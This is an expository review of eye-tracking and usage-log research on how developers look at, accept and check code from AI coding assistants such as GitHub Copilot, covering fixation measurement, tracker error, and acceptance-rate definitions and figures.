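# How Developers Read AI-Generated Code: Evidence from Eye Tracking and Usage Logs

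## What eye trackers and usage logs record

AI coding assistants use large language models to write source code for software developers. Some of that code is wrong, and the developer who asked for it usually has to find the errors. Developers can describe in surveys and interviews how carefully they check the code, but people remember their own attention poorly, so researchers have turned to eye trackers and usage logs. An eye tracker records where on the screen a person looks. A usage log, also called telemetry, is the time-stamped record that an editor or assistant keeps of events such as a suggestion appearing, a key press or a program run. Screen recordings and the session logs of coding agents capture some of what these two miss.

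Developers see AI-written code in three forms. An inline suggestion appears in grey at the cursor while the developer types, and the developer can accept it with one key. GitHub Copilot, the assistant in most of the early studies, works this way. A chat answer mixes code with explanation in a panel or browser window beside the developer's code, and the developer copies over whatever looks useful. A coding agent edits the files itself, runs commands and returns a finished change. The developer then sees a diff, a list of the lines added and removed, often on the web page of a pull request, where a team discusses a change before merging it. A suggestion may stay on screen in one spot for a second or two, while an agent's change can span many files and windows. Researchers designed most of their recording tools for code that stays in one place in an editor, and this mismatch causes much of the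 difficulty in the field.

### From eye samples to dwell time

Most research eye trackers shine infrared light at the eye and film its reflection from the cornea. As the eye turns, the reflection shifts relative to the centre of the pupil, and software uses the shift to calculate where on the screen the person is looking. To calibrate the software, the person first looks at a set of known points, typically 5, 9 or 13. *A Cookbook for Eye Tracking in Software Engineering* (Grabinger, Al Madi and colleagues, 2025) gives sampling rates of 30 to 60 samples a second for webcam trackers and up to 1,200 for research devices. Each sample contains a time and screen coordinates, and research devices also record pupil size.

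A reader's eye rests on one spot (a fixation), then jumps to another (a saccade), and it takes in detail only while it rests. Sharp vision covers an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Software therefore sorts the gaze samples into fixations and saccades. Some algorithms look for samples that stay within a small area for a minimum time, and others look for periods when the gaze moves more slowly than a threshold. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule made for source code. Gaze that stays on the same token for more than 200 milliseconds counts as a fixation, and a transition of at most 50 milliseconds between two fixations counts as a saccade. A token is the smallest meaningful unit in a programming language, such as a name, a keyword or a bracket.

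Their tracker took 60 samples a second, or one every 16.7 milliseconds. One record they print covers 18 consecutive samples, over 286 milliseconds, on the name `printSummaryView` in line 26 of a Java file. That record is the first row below, and the remaining rows are invented to show how the sum continues.

| Samples | Duration | Where the gaze falls | Under the 200 ms rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 286 ms | `printSummaryView`, line 26 | Fixation |
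| 2 | 33 ms | In transit | Saccade |
| 15 | 250 ms | A variable in line 30 | Fixation |
| 2 | 33 ms | In transit | Saccade |
| 21 | 350 ms | `printSummaryView`, line 26 | Fixation |
| 6 | 100 ms | A bracket in line 26 | Too short to count |

To add these up, the researcher must choose areas of interest, the regions of the screen where gaze is counted separately. An area can be a token, a line, a function or a whole suggestion. Dwell time is the total time the gaze rests in one area. Here `printSummaryView` has a dwell time of 636 milliseconds. Line 26 also has a dwell time of 636 milliseconds if only fixations are counted, but 736 if every sample on the line is counted.

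Dwell times from two studies are comparable only if the studies drew their areas of interest and set their thresholds in the same way. Suppose a developer skims a line and spends 150 milliseconds on each of three names in it. A rule that applies a longer threshold to each token separately would record no fixation on the line, although the developer looked at it for 450 milliseconds. A fast reader of simple code can therefore look like someone who skipped it.

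### Matching gaze to code that moves

An eye tracker records only points on a screen, so the Copilot study used CodeGRITS, a plugin for JetBrains editors, to match those points to code. Tang, An and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *CodeGRITS*. The plugin first converts each gaze point into a position relative to the top left corner of the visible code. It then finds the line and column displayed there and uses the editor's parser to identify the token at that place. Finally, it moves up the syntax tree, the nested structure of the program, from the token to the statement, method and class around it. One sample on `printSummaryView` therefore also counts as a look at the method that contains the call. The lookup happens on average 4.32 milliseconds after the sample, according to CodeGRITS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, so the text has rarely scrolled away by then.

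Editing causes more trouble for eye tracking than scrolling does. Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *gazel*, give the example of a developer who looks at the variable `frequency` on line 71 and then inserts a new line at 66. The code below moves down one line, so the fixation recorded at line 71 now points at blank space. To correct for this, they log every edit, reconstruct the file as it stood at each moment, and give each token an ID that stays the same when the token moves. Gaze that coincides with an edit drops out of the data because it matches no single version of the file. Accepting an AI suggestion shifts code in the same way, but it can move the rest of the file down twenty lines at once.

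Even this method misses inline suggestions, because the editor draws the grey text on the screen without adding it to the file. If the developer keeps typing, the suggestion vanishes without having been part of any version that could be rebuilt. CodeGRITS has a related fault. When a completion list opens inside the editor, the plugin records gaze on the list as gaze on the code underneath. Its makers acknowledge this in the FAQ and have found no fix. Grey suggestions can cause the same error, which is a serious problem for anyone measuring how long developers look at a suggestion before accepting it. The effect on the study by Tang and colleagues was limited because they had Copilot generate the faulty code beforehand and placed it in the files, so most of what participants had to inspect was ordinary text.

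*PosEyeDOM* (Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz, April 2026) presents a browser extension that tracks the grey text of code suggestions. It runs in the web version of the editor VS Code, where everything on the screen is an element of a web page with a known position. The extension finds the elements that make up a suggestion and logs their rectangle, their text and the times at which they appear and disappear. Researchers can then overlay these labelled areas of interest on a gaze recording.

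Such a log depends on many judgements, as the tool's documentation shows in a code repository under the account name Taremeh. By default, the extension logs positions every 200 milliseconds, which is as long as a short fixation. It pads each rectangle by 44 pixels at the sides and 22 above and below. Twenty-two pixels is roughly the height of a line of code at common font sizes, so a look at the neighbouring line can count as a look at the suggestion. The extension also infers acceptance by checking, about 150 milliseconds after the grey text disappears, whether the same text is in the file. It may therefore miss an acceptance when a developer takes only part of a suggestion, and it can record a false one when identical code was already further down the file.

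Neither tool covers chat answers or agents' changes that appear outside the editor. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026), a prototype from JetBrains Research, is designed to cover all three forms with an ordinary webcam. A plugin assigns the estimated gaze to a line in the editor and stores a "line visit", which holds the line's text, the timing and, where available, the version of the file, so that a researcher can replay the visit after the file has changed. A companion window in the browser does the same for assistant conversations and for the local history of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, including old diffs, but only if the developer reads them in that window. The paper treats visits as estimates of exposure and notes that nobody has yet evaluated how often the tool picks the right line during natural reading. The demonstration used mouse movements and made-up content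 in place of participants.

*iTrace-Chrome* (Rohrs, Kozak and colleagues, 2026) connects research-grade eye trackers to live web pages, including GitHub pull request pages, and follows the developer across browser tabs. Each type of page needs its own script to identify the relevant elements.

### Recording error in lines of code

The CodeGRITS makers call their mapping from screen to code 100% accurate and attribute any remaining error to the tracker. That is fair, but the remaining error is large. Shamy and Feitelson note in *Identifying Lines and Interpreting Vertical Jumps in Eye Tracking Studies* that makers of laboratory trackers mostly claim an accuracy of 0.5 to 1 degree of visual angle. Participants in their study sat on average 69 centimetres from the screen, where that angle spans 0.6 to 1.2 centimetres. A line of 13-point type at standard spacing is about 0.55 centimetres high,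 so a good tracker that meets its claimed accuracy can be off by one to two lines of code at a size developers might use.

Shamy and Feitelson tested how accurately eye tracking identifies the line being read by giving 17 students tasks, such as counting a letter, that forced them to concentrate on one known line. For most participants the recorded fixations were above the line, sometimes well above it, and for a few they were below. Correcting the data for each person removes much of this bias, but Shamy and Feitelson conclude that identifying a line reliably may still require unnaturally large type and spacing. Part of the error comes from the eye rather than the device. Sharp central vision spans about 2 degrees, which can cover more than four lines of code, so a person can read a line without looking exactly at it. Tang and colleagues set their editor to 20-point type, which makes lines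 easier for the tracker to distinguish but leaves less code on the screen than a developer would normally see.

Errors also grow during a session. As people shift in their seats and the light changes, the calibration gradually becomes less accurate. This drift moves fixations on a page of code from one line to the next in a consistent direction, so averaging does not remove it. Researchers can recalibrate between tasks, as Tang and colleagues did, or correct the data afterwards. Most correction algorithms assume that people read line by line, but people do not read code that way. Guarnera, Behler and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Fixation Error Correction to Support Eye Tracking Studies on Source Code* that an earlier method built for code identified the right line with about 90% accuracy and the right token with 59% accuracy. Their own method uses the program's syntax to estimate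 which token the reader meant to look at, and improves on uncorrected data by about 40%. A claim about which function a developer looked at is therefore more reliable than one about which variable.

Webcams are much less accurate. In the largest test so far, reported in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?* (Belopolsky and Perdreau, 2026), 505 people used a webcam tracker called Chiasm at home. Belopolsky and Perdreau work for the company that makes it. Right after calibration, the average error on the nine screen positions used for calibration was 2.39 centimetres, or a little over four lines of 13-point code. It was 3.18 centimetres (nearly six lines) on a second check with thirteen static dots, and 3.77 centimetres (nearly seven lines) after three minutes of a game that encouraged head movement. In a comparison using the same protocol, WebGazer, the free tracker that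 online studies use most, was off by 4.51 centimetres, compared with 2.18 for Chiasm.

These figures measure error in any direction, but only vertical error places a look on the wrong line. If errors were equally likely in every direction, an error of 2.39 centimetres would have an average vertical part of about 1.5 centimetres, or just under three lines. The actual vertical error is probably larger, because webcam trackers are less accurate vertically than horizontally, according to a comparison that *WebQAmGaze* (2023) cites. After calibration, GAZEAIDE shows five more targets and reports the vertical error as a share of the editor's line height, which is the relevant unit here.

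Fang, Wallace and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion for code in *Investigating the Feasibility of Conducting Webcam-Based Eye-Tracking Studies in Code Comprehension*. They recorded 49 people with a webcam and a research-grade tracker at the same time, and another 10 outside the laboratory. The webcam recorded reasonably well which meaningful structures people looked at but was less reliable for single tokens, and data from the remote sessions were even noisier. A researcher using a webcam can therefore plausibly tell whether someone looked at a twenty-line function, but not whether they looked at the one faulty condition inside it.

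### What a usage log holds

Telemetry has none of these spatial problems. It also needs no special hardware, so log studies can cover far more developers than the 28 in Tang and colleagues' laboratory study. Older loggers recorded keystrokes and editor commands but did not identify AI suggestions or show whether developers accepted or reused them. *CodeWatcher* (2025) was intended to fill this gap.

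The record below shows what such data look like. All rows but the first come from a sample that Tang and colleagues print, with times converted to seconds after acceptance. The first row is an assumption, because the sample has no entry for when the suggestion appeared. The sample is meant to illustrate the format, so it may leave out events between those shown.

| Time | Event | File |
|---|---|---|
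| −2.5 s | Suggestion shown (assumed) | Lion.java |
| 0.0 s | Suggestion accepted (`copilot.applyInlays`) | Lion.java |
| 35.3 s | Text typed | Reptile.java |
| 47.2 s | Jump to a declaration | Lion.java |
| 56.6 s | Text pasted | Lion.java |
| 83.2 s | Program run | ZooSystem.java |

The first two rows give the response time, the interval from the display of a suggestion to the developer's next action, here 2.5 seconds. Some log studies call this interval "dwell time", which can cause confusion because dwell time in eye tracking measures gaze, and logs don't record gaze. The developer may have studied the suggestion for the full 2.5 seconds, or looked at it for 0.6 seconds and spent the rest on the comment above or on a phone. Response time also ends when the developer accepts the suggestion, while dwell time on the same lines can increase for as long as the developer keeps reading them.

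The log records nothing for the next 35 seconds, when the developer could have been reading the new code carefully or talking to a colleague. The typing then happens in a different file, and the log doesn't show whether the suggestion prompted it. The pasted text might have come from a chat answer or from ten lines further up. CodeGRITS does not track activity outside the editor, so its makers recommend also recording the screen. The log shows that the program started, but not whether execution reached the accepted lines. CodeGRITS also saves the program's output, but the log alone doesn't show whether anyone read it.

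### Five meanings of "reviewed"

When a developer or a company says that someone reviewed AI-written code, "reviewed" can mean any of five things. The code may have been displayed in the visible part of a window. The developer may have looked at it, with at least one fixation landing on it. They may have read enough of it to follow what it does. They may have understood it well enough to explain its behaviour or notice a mistake. Or someone may have tested it by running it and comparing the result with the expected one.

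| Meaning | Usage log | Eye tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed | Yes, if it stores the visible lines or the suggestion's position | Only together with such a log |
| Looked at | No | Yes: close to the line with a laboratory tracker and large type, by the block with a webcam |
| Read | No | In part, from the order and coverage of fixations |
| Understood | No, though a correct repair is a sign of it | Only by inference |
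| Tested | Yes, if the run takes place inside the recorded tool | No |

A developer can run code without reading any of it, or read it closely without running it, so a high score in one row is not evidence of a high score in the others.

Reading is harder to infer from gaze than the table suggests. In an experiment by Shamy and Feitelson, participants who only had to count letters in one line kept looking back at the question and re-checking that they had the right line. Their gaze resembled that of people reading code. When people look back and forth over a program, they are therefore probably just finding their place some of the time, and a researcher who treats every return to a line as a sign of thought will overestimate how much thinking took place.

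Neither eye trackers nor usage logs measure understanding. Researchers assess it by asking questions, having participants think aloud, or planting an error and seeing who finds it. To connect gaze to thought, eye-tracking studies rely on the eye-mind assumption, which holds that the mind is processing whatever the eye fixates on. In their paper on CodeGRITS, Tang and colleagues cite work in psychology and human-computer interaction that supports this assumption. Grabinger and colleagues list it as a limitation of the method because people's minds can wander while their eyes stay on the page. Experiments are needed to determine whether looking longer at AI-written code goes with checking it better, a question covered in a later section.

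A run in an editor log used to mean that a developer had started the program. Coding agents now run programs and tests themselves, and their session logs record those runs in detail, so code can count as tested before it has appeared on anyone's screen.

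## How much of an inline suggestion gets looked at

*An Eye for AI* (Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz, ICSE 2026) reports that developers never looked at about half of the inline suggestions that appeared on their screens, and used fewer than a quarter of the ones they did look at. Looks averaged about 0.9 seconds per suggestion. The researchers, who also built the PosEyeDOM logger described earlier, recorded 35 professional and student developers during programming sessions and combined high-resolution gaze data with logs of the suggestions and the developers' edits.

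### From displayed to used

For every 100 suggestions, the results work out roughly as follows.

| Outcome | Suggestions |
|---|---|
| Displayed | 100 |
| Never looked at | about 50 |
| Looked at | about 50 |
| Looked at but not used | at least 38 |
| Looked at and used | at most 12 |

If developers looked at every suggestion they accepted, the last row gives the total number used. Accepting a suggestion without looking at it would raise that total, and would also be the clearest sign of carelessness that a gaze recording could contain.

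Fifty looks of 0.9 seconds add up to 45 seconds, or nearly four seconds for each suggestion developers use. If they look at every suggestion for the same length of time, they spend about 34 of the 45 seconds on suggestions they don't use.

Alakmeh and colleagues argue that each suggestion also causes a "micro-interruption" that disrupts the developer's flow. Someone halfway through a line has to stop, judge a different version of it and then return to their own plan, and the 45 seconds of looking time cover only the judging. The half of suggestions that developers don't look at could presumably interrupt them only through something like grey text flickering at the edge of vision. Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) also saw interruptions when they watched 21 beginners solve a C++ exercise with Copilot and ChatGPT. In *The Widening Gap*, they added "interruption" to an existing list of difficulties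 that novice programmers face.

Seen and unseen suggestions are harder to separate than the table implies. Grey text appears at the cursor, where the developer is often already looking, so a fixation can land on it even if the developer isn't interested. A developer can also notice a ten-line block without looking directly at it, and keep typing until it goes away. Results can also depend on the program a researcher uses to process the gaze data, as Dörzapf, Peitek and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Analysis Tools Affect Outcomes of Eye-Tracking Studies*. "About half" is therefore better read as a rough share than as a constant of developer behaviour.

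### What fits into 0.9 seconds

Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, put a typical fixation at 200 to 300 milliseconds. If each jump between fixations takes up to 50 milliseconds, a developer has time for three or four fixations in 0.9 seconds.

How much code a developer gets through in 0.9 seconds depends on how they read. For *From Tokens to Structure*, Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026) needed a comfortable pace for revealing code on a screen. They converted the usual speed of silent reading in English, 175 to 300 words a minute, to 200 to 340 milliseconds per token. Pilot participants with basic Java knowledge found this neither too fast nor too slow. At that pace, a developer reads three or four tokens in 0.9 seconds, about the length of `return total / count`. The loop header `for (int num = 2; num <= limit; num++)`, from one of their test programs, has 14 tokens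 if every bracket and semicolon counts, and would take three to five seconds. A ten-line function of 80 tokens would take 16 to 27 seconds.

These estimates are somewhat pessimistic, since one fixation can take in several tokens. Su and colleagues also summarise earlier research in which experts read selectively, paying more attention to a method's signature (its name, inputs and type of result) than to its body. Three fixations on a signature can be enough to see that a suggested function does the wrong job.

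They are rarely enough to see that the suggestion does the right job correctly. In the loop above, `<` in place of `<=` would leave out the last number, and a developer could miss this while recognising the line as an ordinary loop. So 0.9 seconds can be enough to reject a suggestion, or to accept a short line that the developer was about to type anyway. In that time, a developer can do almost none of the checking that a longer block needs.

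### Careless checking or quick dismissal

The 0.9 seconds could mean that developers are efficiently dismissing text they never asked for, or that they are carelessly glancing at code that could contain errors. The first reading has considerable support, because most of the suggestions in the count went unused. A rejected suggestion can't put a bug into the program, however little attention it got. At worst, the developer misses some useful code and has to write it by hand.

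Reading every suggestion in full would also take much longer. If each of the 100 suggestions had ten tokens, a developer reading at the pace that Su and colleagues used would need 200 to 340 seconds, compared with the 45 seconds in the count above. The developer would still want only about a dozen of the suggestions, and each full reading would prolong the interruption.

The study of beginners by Prather and colleagues gives some support to this view. The students accepted between 10% and 53% of Copilot's suggestions, and 20 of the 21 finished the exercise. Those who worked fastest mostly had the code in mind already and ignored suggestions that were wrong or unhelpful, while those who struggled were more easily led astray. The study covered one small course whose professor had taught with Copilot from the first day, so it shows that quick dismissal can be skilful but not how often it is.

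But developers also use some suggestions, and how long they look at these matters much more. An average over all suggestions does not show how long those looks were. The table below divides the same 50 looks in three ways, using invented times that average about 0.9 seconds in each row.

| Pattern | Look at each of 38 unused | Look at each of 12 used |
|---|---|---|
| Equal attention | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |
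| Quick dismissal, longer look before use | 0.4 s | 2.5 s |
| Puzzling over misfits, near-automatic use | 1.1 s | 0.3 s |

Developers who follow the second pattern look mainly at code that will stay, while those who follow the third look mainly at code that is about to disappear and accept the rest almost without looking. Researchers have to separate the looks by the suggestion's outcome to tell these patterns apart. *An Eye for AI* comes with a published *Replication Package* (2026) containing its data and scripts, and a companion web app that plays back the sessions, so others can try such splits.

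The average does limit how long developers could have spent on each suggestion they used. Even if the 38 unused suggestions had taken no time, the 12 used ones would have received an average of 3.75 seconds each, enough to read 11 to 19 tokens, or a line or two of code. If developers used only five, the limit would rise to nine seconds each. Either way, they had little time to read long blocks carefully before accepting them.

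A look of 0.9 seconds may be a complete reading of a three-token suggestion but only a glance at the first line of a thirty-line one. How much the developer can check in that time also depends on their purpose. Prather and colleagues summarise earlier research on professionals that distinguishes "acceleration", in which developers use Copilot to finish a task faster, from "exploration", in which they use it to look for possible approaches. During acceleration, the developer can compare the suggestion with a line already in mind. The same 0.9 seconds would be a much weaker check during exploration, when the developer has no such line.

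A short look before acceptance may also mean that the developer intends to check the code later. *An Empirical Study of Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing AI-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues), an eye-tracking study with nine participants, found that developers accepted most of the generated code and scrutinised it afterwards. Once a developer accepts a suggestion, it becomes ordinary text, so later looks at it no longer count as looks at a suggestion.

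To see whether developers evaluate suggestions critically, Hutchison, Applebaum and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, add attention checks, covered later.

### Copilot compared with a human partner

The usual evidence that developers read suggestions carelessly is older. *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022) compared programming with Copilot to pair programming, in which a "driver" types code while a "navigator" watches for problems. Al Madi had 21 computer science students build a text version of Minesweeper in Python. Each worked for 20 minutes with Copilot, 10 as driver with a human partner and 10 as navigator, in random order. An eye tracker sampled their gaze 1,000 times a second, and Al Madi treated each token as a separate area of interest. He discarded recordings with large errors, many of them from people who wore glasses, which left 15 participants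 for the gaze analysis.

| Average per token | Copilot | Driver | Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fixations | 2.10 | 2.38 | 2.33 |
| Total fixation time | 585 ms | 696 ms | 664 ms |
| First fixation | 273 ms | 284 ms | 279 ms |

Participants spent 16% less time on a token when using Copilot than as drivers, and 12% less than as navigators. Copilot's code doesn't seem to have been easier to read. Five programmers who did not know where the code came from rated the readability of 20 snippets from 0 to 4. The average was 2.1 for Copilot's code, 2.1 for code from the navigator sessions and 2.4 for code from the driver sessions. Copilot's code was also significantly more complex on one of the standard measures. Al Madi saw some participants accept suggestions with little or no inspection. He concluded that programmers direct less visual attention to Copilot's code, and suggested that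 over-reliance on the tool might be the reason.

The drop is modest, and several features of the study's design could explain part of it. Al Madi compared whole sessions without separating the code by who wrote it, so the code in a Copilot session includes lines that the participant typed, and a driver naturally looks at code while typing it. The navigator sessions are a fairer comparison, but a navigator has little to do except watch code appear at the speed of someone else's typing.

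Participants also wrote more code with Copilot, producing 19 logical lines compared with 11 as drivers and 15 as navigators over equal periods. This difference did not meet the study's threshold for significance. Spreading the same looking time over 19 lines instead of 15 would by itself cut the time per line by about a fifth, more than the measured drop. Al Madi's areas of interest also appear to include grey text. Tokens in a rejected suggestion disappear, so participants can't look at them again, and quick rejections would also lower the average.

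The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for a six-millisecond difference in first fixation between Copilot and navigator. That result would be very unlikely with 15 people if each counted once per condition, so the tests presumably treated every token as a separate observation. Tokens read by the same 15 students are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger than the published values imply.

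Measurement error is a smaller worry. Al Madi kept recordings with errors of up to 1.5 degrees, or roughly three lines of code, but this should affect all three kinds of session about equally. The participants were students, some in their first programming course, using a 2022 version of Copilot. The result is best taken as an early sign that people look somewhat less at code when an AI helps write it, but it doesn't show that they check it badly.

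Al Madi noticed that some suggestions were so long that participants had to scroll to see all of them, and proposed that assistants show shorter pieces more gradually. Su and colleagues have since tested a similar idea with 53 people, most of whom had three to five years of programming experience. Each participant read three short Java programs. One was visible all at once, one appeared character by character, and one appeared in meaningful pieces, with the outline of a loop before its details. Participants made fewer but longer fixations when code appeared gradually. The way an assistant displays code can therefore change how people look at it, but these participants had been told to expect questions about the code and could not dismiss it with the next keystroke, as developers can with a suggestion.

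### Related evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the count of unseen suggestions with other developers or a newer assistant. Several recent studies measure something similar, with mixed results.

Fraser, Deng and Thai (2025), in *How customization supports developer engagement*, tracked the eyes of student developers at UC Berkeley who had one to five years of Python experience. During mechanical work, such as installing packages and writing routine code, the students gave nearly 19% of their visual attention to the AI chat. When they had to work out what a cryptic function did, the share fell below 1%. They ignored even accurate suggestions that would have saved them time, often because they wanted to stay in control and understand the code themselves. A chat panel is easier to ignore than grey text at the cursor, but the students were clearly ignoring the AI because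 they were thinking hard about the code. The share of inline suggestions that go unseen probably also varies with the task, which a single figure for a whole session would hide.

In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mental effort by recording brain activity, eye movements, skin conductance and heart rate while students in Bari and Copenhagen programmed with and without AI. With AI, one ratio of brain-wave strengths was lower during the first task, and the students blinked more during the second. The researchers regard both results as consistent with lower engagement when the AI takes over producing code. But each difference appeared in only one of the two tasks, and they found no difference in skin conductance or heart rate. Engagement over a whole task could also fall because students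 write less, even if they read just as carefully.

The same paper cites a closer match to Al Madi's result. In a 2025 comparison of human and AI programming partners, Welter and colleagues found that developers accepted the AI's suggestions with less scrutiny than a person's. This finding concerns accepted suggestions, the ones for which a short look carries a risk. They made up at most 12 of every 100 suggestions in the count by Alakmeh and colleagues.

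## What acceptance rates and response times can show

A company that runs a coding assistant can easily count accepted suggestions, because the assistant's telemetry records each one. Outsiders can't easily count them. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) note that inline completion leaves no explicit traces in a project's files, whereas coding agents often sign their changes. Most published figures therefore come from the companies themselves or from researchers with access to their logs.

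An acceptance rate is the number of suggestions that developers accept divided by the number they could have accepted. Researchers define both numbers in several ways, and the choice of definitions can triple the rate.

### Accepted out of how many?

At JetBrains, 31% of generated completions reach the screen, and developers accept 31% of those, according to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026). An assistant may drop a suggestion before showing it because the developer has kept typing or because a filter predicts a rejection. The first two rows below apply the JetBrains percentages to 1,000 generated suggestions. The third row is invented and assumes that 110 of the displayed suggestions left the screen within 750 milliseconds, 100 because the developer kept typing and 10 because the developer accepted them.

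| Denominator | Suggestions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 1,000 | 96 | 9.6% |
| Displayed | 310 | 96 | 31% |
| Displayed for at least 750 ms | 200 | 86 | 43% |

Meta uses the 750-millisecond rule for CodeCompose, its internal assistant, to count only suggestions that developers had a chance to see and comprehend (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2023, *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale*). Under this rule, developers accepted 22% of 4.5 million suggestions. About 16,000 people had used the tool, which Meta rolled out in spring 2023.

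The rule makes sense for judging how useful suggestions are, but it is poorly suited to studying whether developers read them. Applied literally, it removes every suggestion that a developer accepts in under 750 milliseconds, and those are the ones most likely to have been accepted unread. It also can't show that a developer looked at a suggestion, which requires gaze data like that of Alakmeh and colleagues.

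Teams also define the numerator differently. JetBrains counts a press of the tab key, while *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) counts a suggestion as accepted only if the developer inserts it without requesting another. Other teams count characters. In *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024), a later paper on CodeCompose, multi-line suggestions made up 16% of those displayed but 42% of the accepted characters. A plain acceptance rate counts a closing bracket the same as a twenty-line function, although the function needs far more checking.

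### From request to persistence

In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) tracked suggestions from before they appeared until ten minutes after acceptance. They matched survey answers from 2,047 people in the free technical preview of GitHub Copilot with four weeks of telemetry from early 2022.

The sequence begins with an "opportunity", a moment when the plugin determines that a completion might be appropriate, for instance because the cursor is not in the middle of a word. The average developer had 13,085 opportunities. Copilot displayed 1,872 suggestions, and the developer accepted 504 of them, which is 27% of the displayed suggestions and 4% of the opportunities.

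The plugin then checked the accepted code after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. It classed a suggestion as unchanged if the text was exactly as accepted, and as mostly unchanged if less than 33% of the text had changed. It measured change by the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the accepted text into the current text. The percentages below are calculated from the average counts per developer.

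| Time after acceptance | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 65% | 86% |
| 120 s | 57% | 81% |
| 300 s | 52% | 78% |
| 600 s | 48% | 76% |

Developers changed about a third of accepted suggestions within 30 seconds, and only about another sixth over the next nine and a half minutes. An early edit is fairly good evidence that the developer went back to the code, though the edit could be as small as a renamed variable. The absence of an edit is much weaker evidence that the developer didn't go back, because they may have reread the code and approved it as it was.

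Ziegler and colleagues tested which of these measures best predicted how productive developers felt. They scored this by averaging each person's agreement with statements such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". Acceptance rate was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.24, which means it accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in perceived productivity. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after 30 seconds had a correlation of 0.06, and the share unchanged after ten minutes had a correlation of zero. To explain why acceptance mattered more than whether the code lasted, the researchers suggest that a rough draft to tinker with can be more useful than a correct but obvious line.

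The evidence best supports using acceptance rate as a weak indicator of satisfaction. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a developer whose faulty tab key accidentally accepts 80% of suggestions would probably not be more productive. That developer would not be reading more carefully either.

### Predicting which suggestions developers reject

If programmers accepted suggestions mainly by judging the code, a model given the code and the suggestion should be able to predict many of their decisions. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, using two weeks of telemetry from 535 Python programmers at Microsoft who used the August 2022 version of Copilot. The data cover 4,749 sessions and almost 1,675 hours of work. Copilot displayed 168,807 suggestions, and the programmers accepted 33,523. The paper gives the acceptance rate as 21.4%, but these counts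 give 19.9%. The higher figure may leave out suggestions with no recorded outcome.

The model predicted whether a programmer would accept a suggestion, using the surrounding code, the suggestion, Copilot's confidence in it and the programmer's last few actions. It was right 81.1% of the time for programmers it had not been trained on, only slightly better than the 78.9% accuracy of always predicting rejection. It was more useful for ranking suggestions, because when given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, it scored the accepted one higher in 78% of cases.

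This is enough to identify many obvious rejections. The model could have hidden about a quarter of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. In a smaller set of sessions, the suggestions it rated least likely to be accepted included single brackets and the ends of words that the programmer was already typing. Mozannar and colleagues suspect that the brackets were too small to notice. Telemetry records a suggestion as rejected when the programmer keeps typing, so some rejections involve no judgement of the code.

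Their best model for predicting how long a programmer would take to respond explained 13% of the variation, not much better than guessing the median every time. The likely reason is that the log doesn't show whether the programmer spent the time between entries checking the suggestion or reading documentation. This gap is the main weakness of telemetry. In a smaller dataset, where 21 programmers labelled what they had been doing, adding those labels raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from 61.9% to 83.6%.

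A more recent model did much better without such labels, mostly because of information other than the code. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used about 66,000 interactions from 113 developers at a large technology company. The model was right 97.3% of the time, while always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time, judging from the reported error rates. The two most useful inputs were the editor version and the developer's own past acceptance rate. Some developers evidently accept far more suggestions than others, but we can't tell from a log whether they are less careful or just ask for easier code. Jiang and colleagues consider the match between a suggestion and the developer's intent the most critical factor, and note that it can't be observed when the suggestion appears.

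### Company figures and what changes them

| Assistant | Date | Denominator | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, survey respondents | Early 2022 | Displayed | 27% |
| GitHub Copilot, Python users at Microsoft | August 2022 version | Displayed | 20–21% |
| Meta CodeCompose | 2023 | Displayed for at least 750 ms | 22% |
| Assistant at an unnamed technology company | Published January 2026 | Accepted or rejected | About 10% |
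| JetBrains cloud completion | Published January 2026 | Displayed | 31% |

These figures don't show a trend, and they can't be used to rank developers by how carefully they read. Even for one tool in one month, the acceptance rate depends on which users are counted. In the weeks that Ziegler and colleagues studied, Copilot users across the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends, while the people who answered the survey accepted 27%.

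Companies can also raise the acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions, even if programmers read them no differently. Suppose Copilot had used the model by Mozannar and colleagues to hide the half of its suggestions least likely to be accepted. In their test data, programmers accepted 225 of every 1,000 suggestions. Hiding 529 of the 1,000 would have removed 46 acceptances, leaving 179 out of 471, and the rate would have risen from 22.5% to 38%. (The paper gives 45.6%, because its formula subtracts about 10 lost acceptances when it should subtract 46. Mozannar and colleagues did expect their figure to be too high.)

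JetBrains saw something similar in live tests. A filter raised the acceptance rate by between 33% and 48%, depending on the programming language, while the share of code that came from completions fell by between 10% and 14%. The groups had only 62 to 151 users each, and the falls were not statistically significant.

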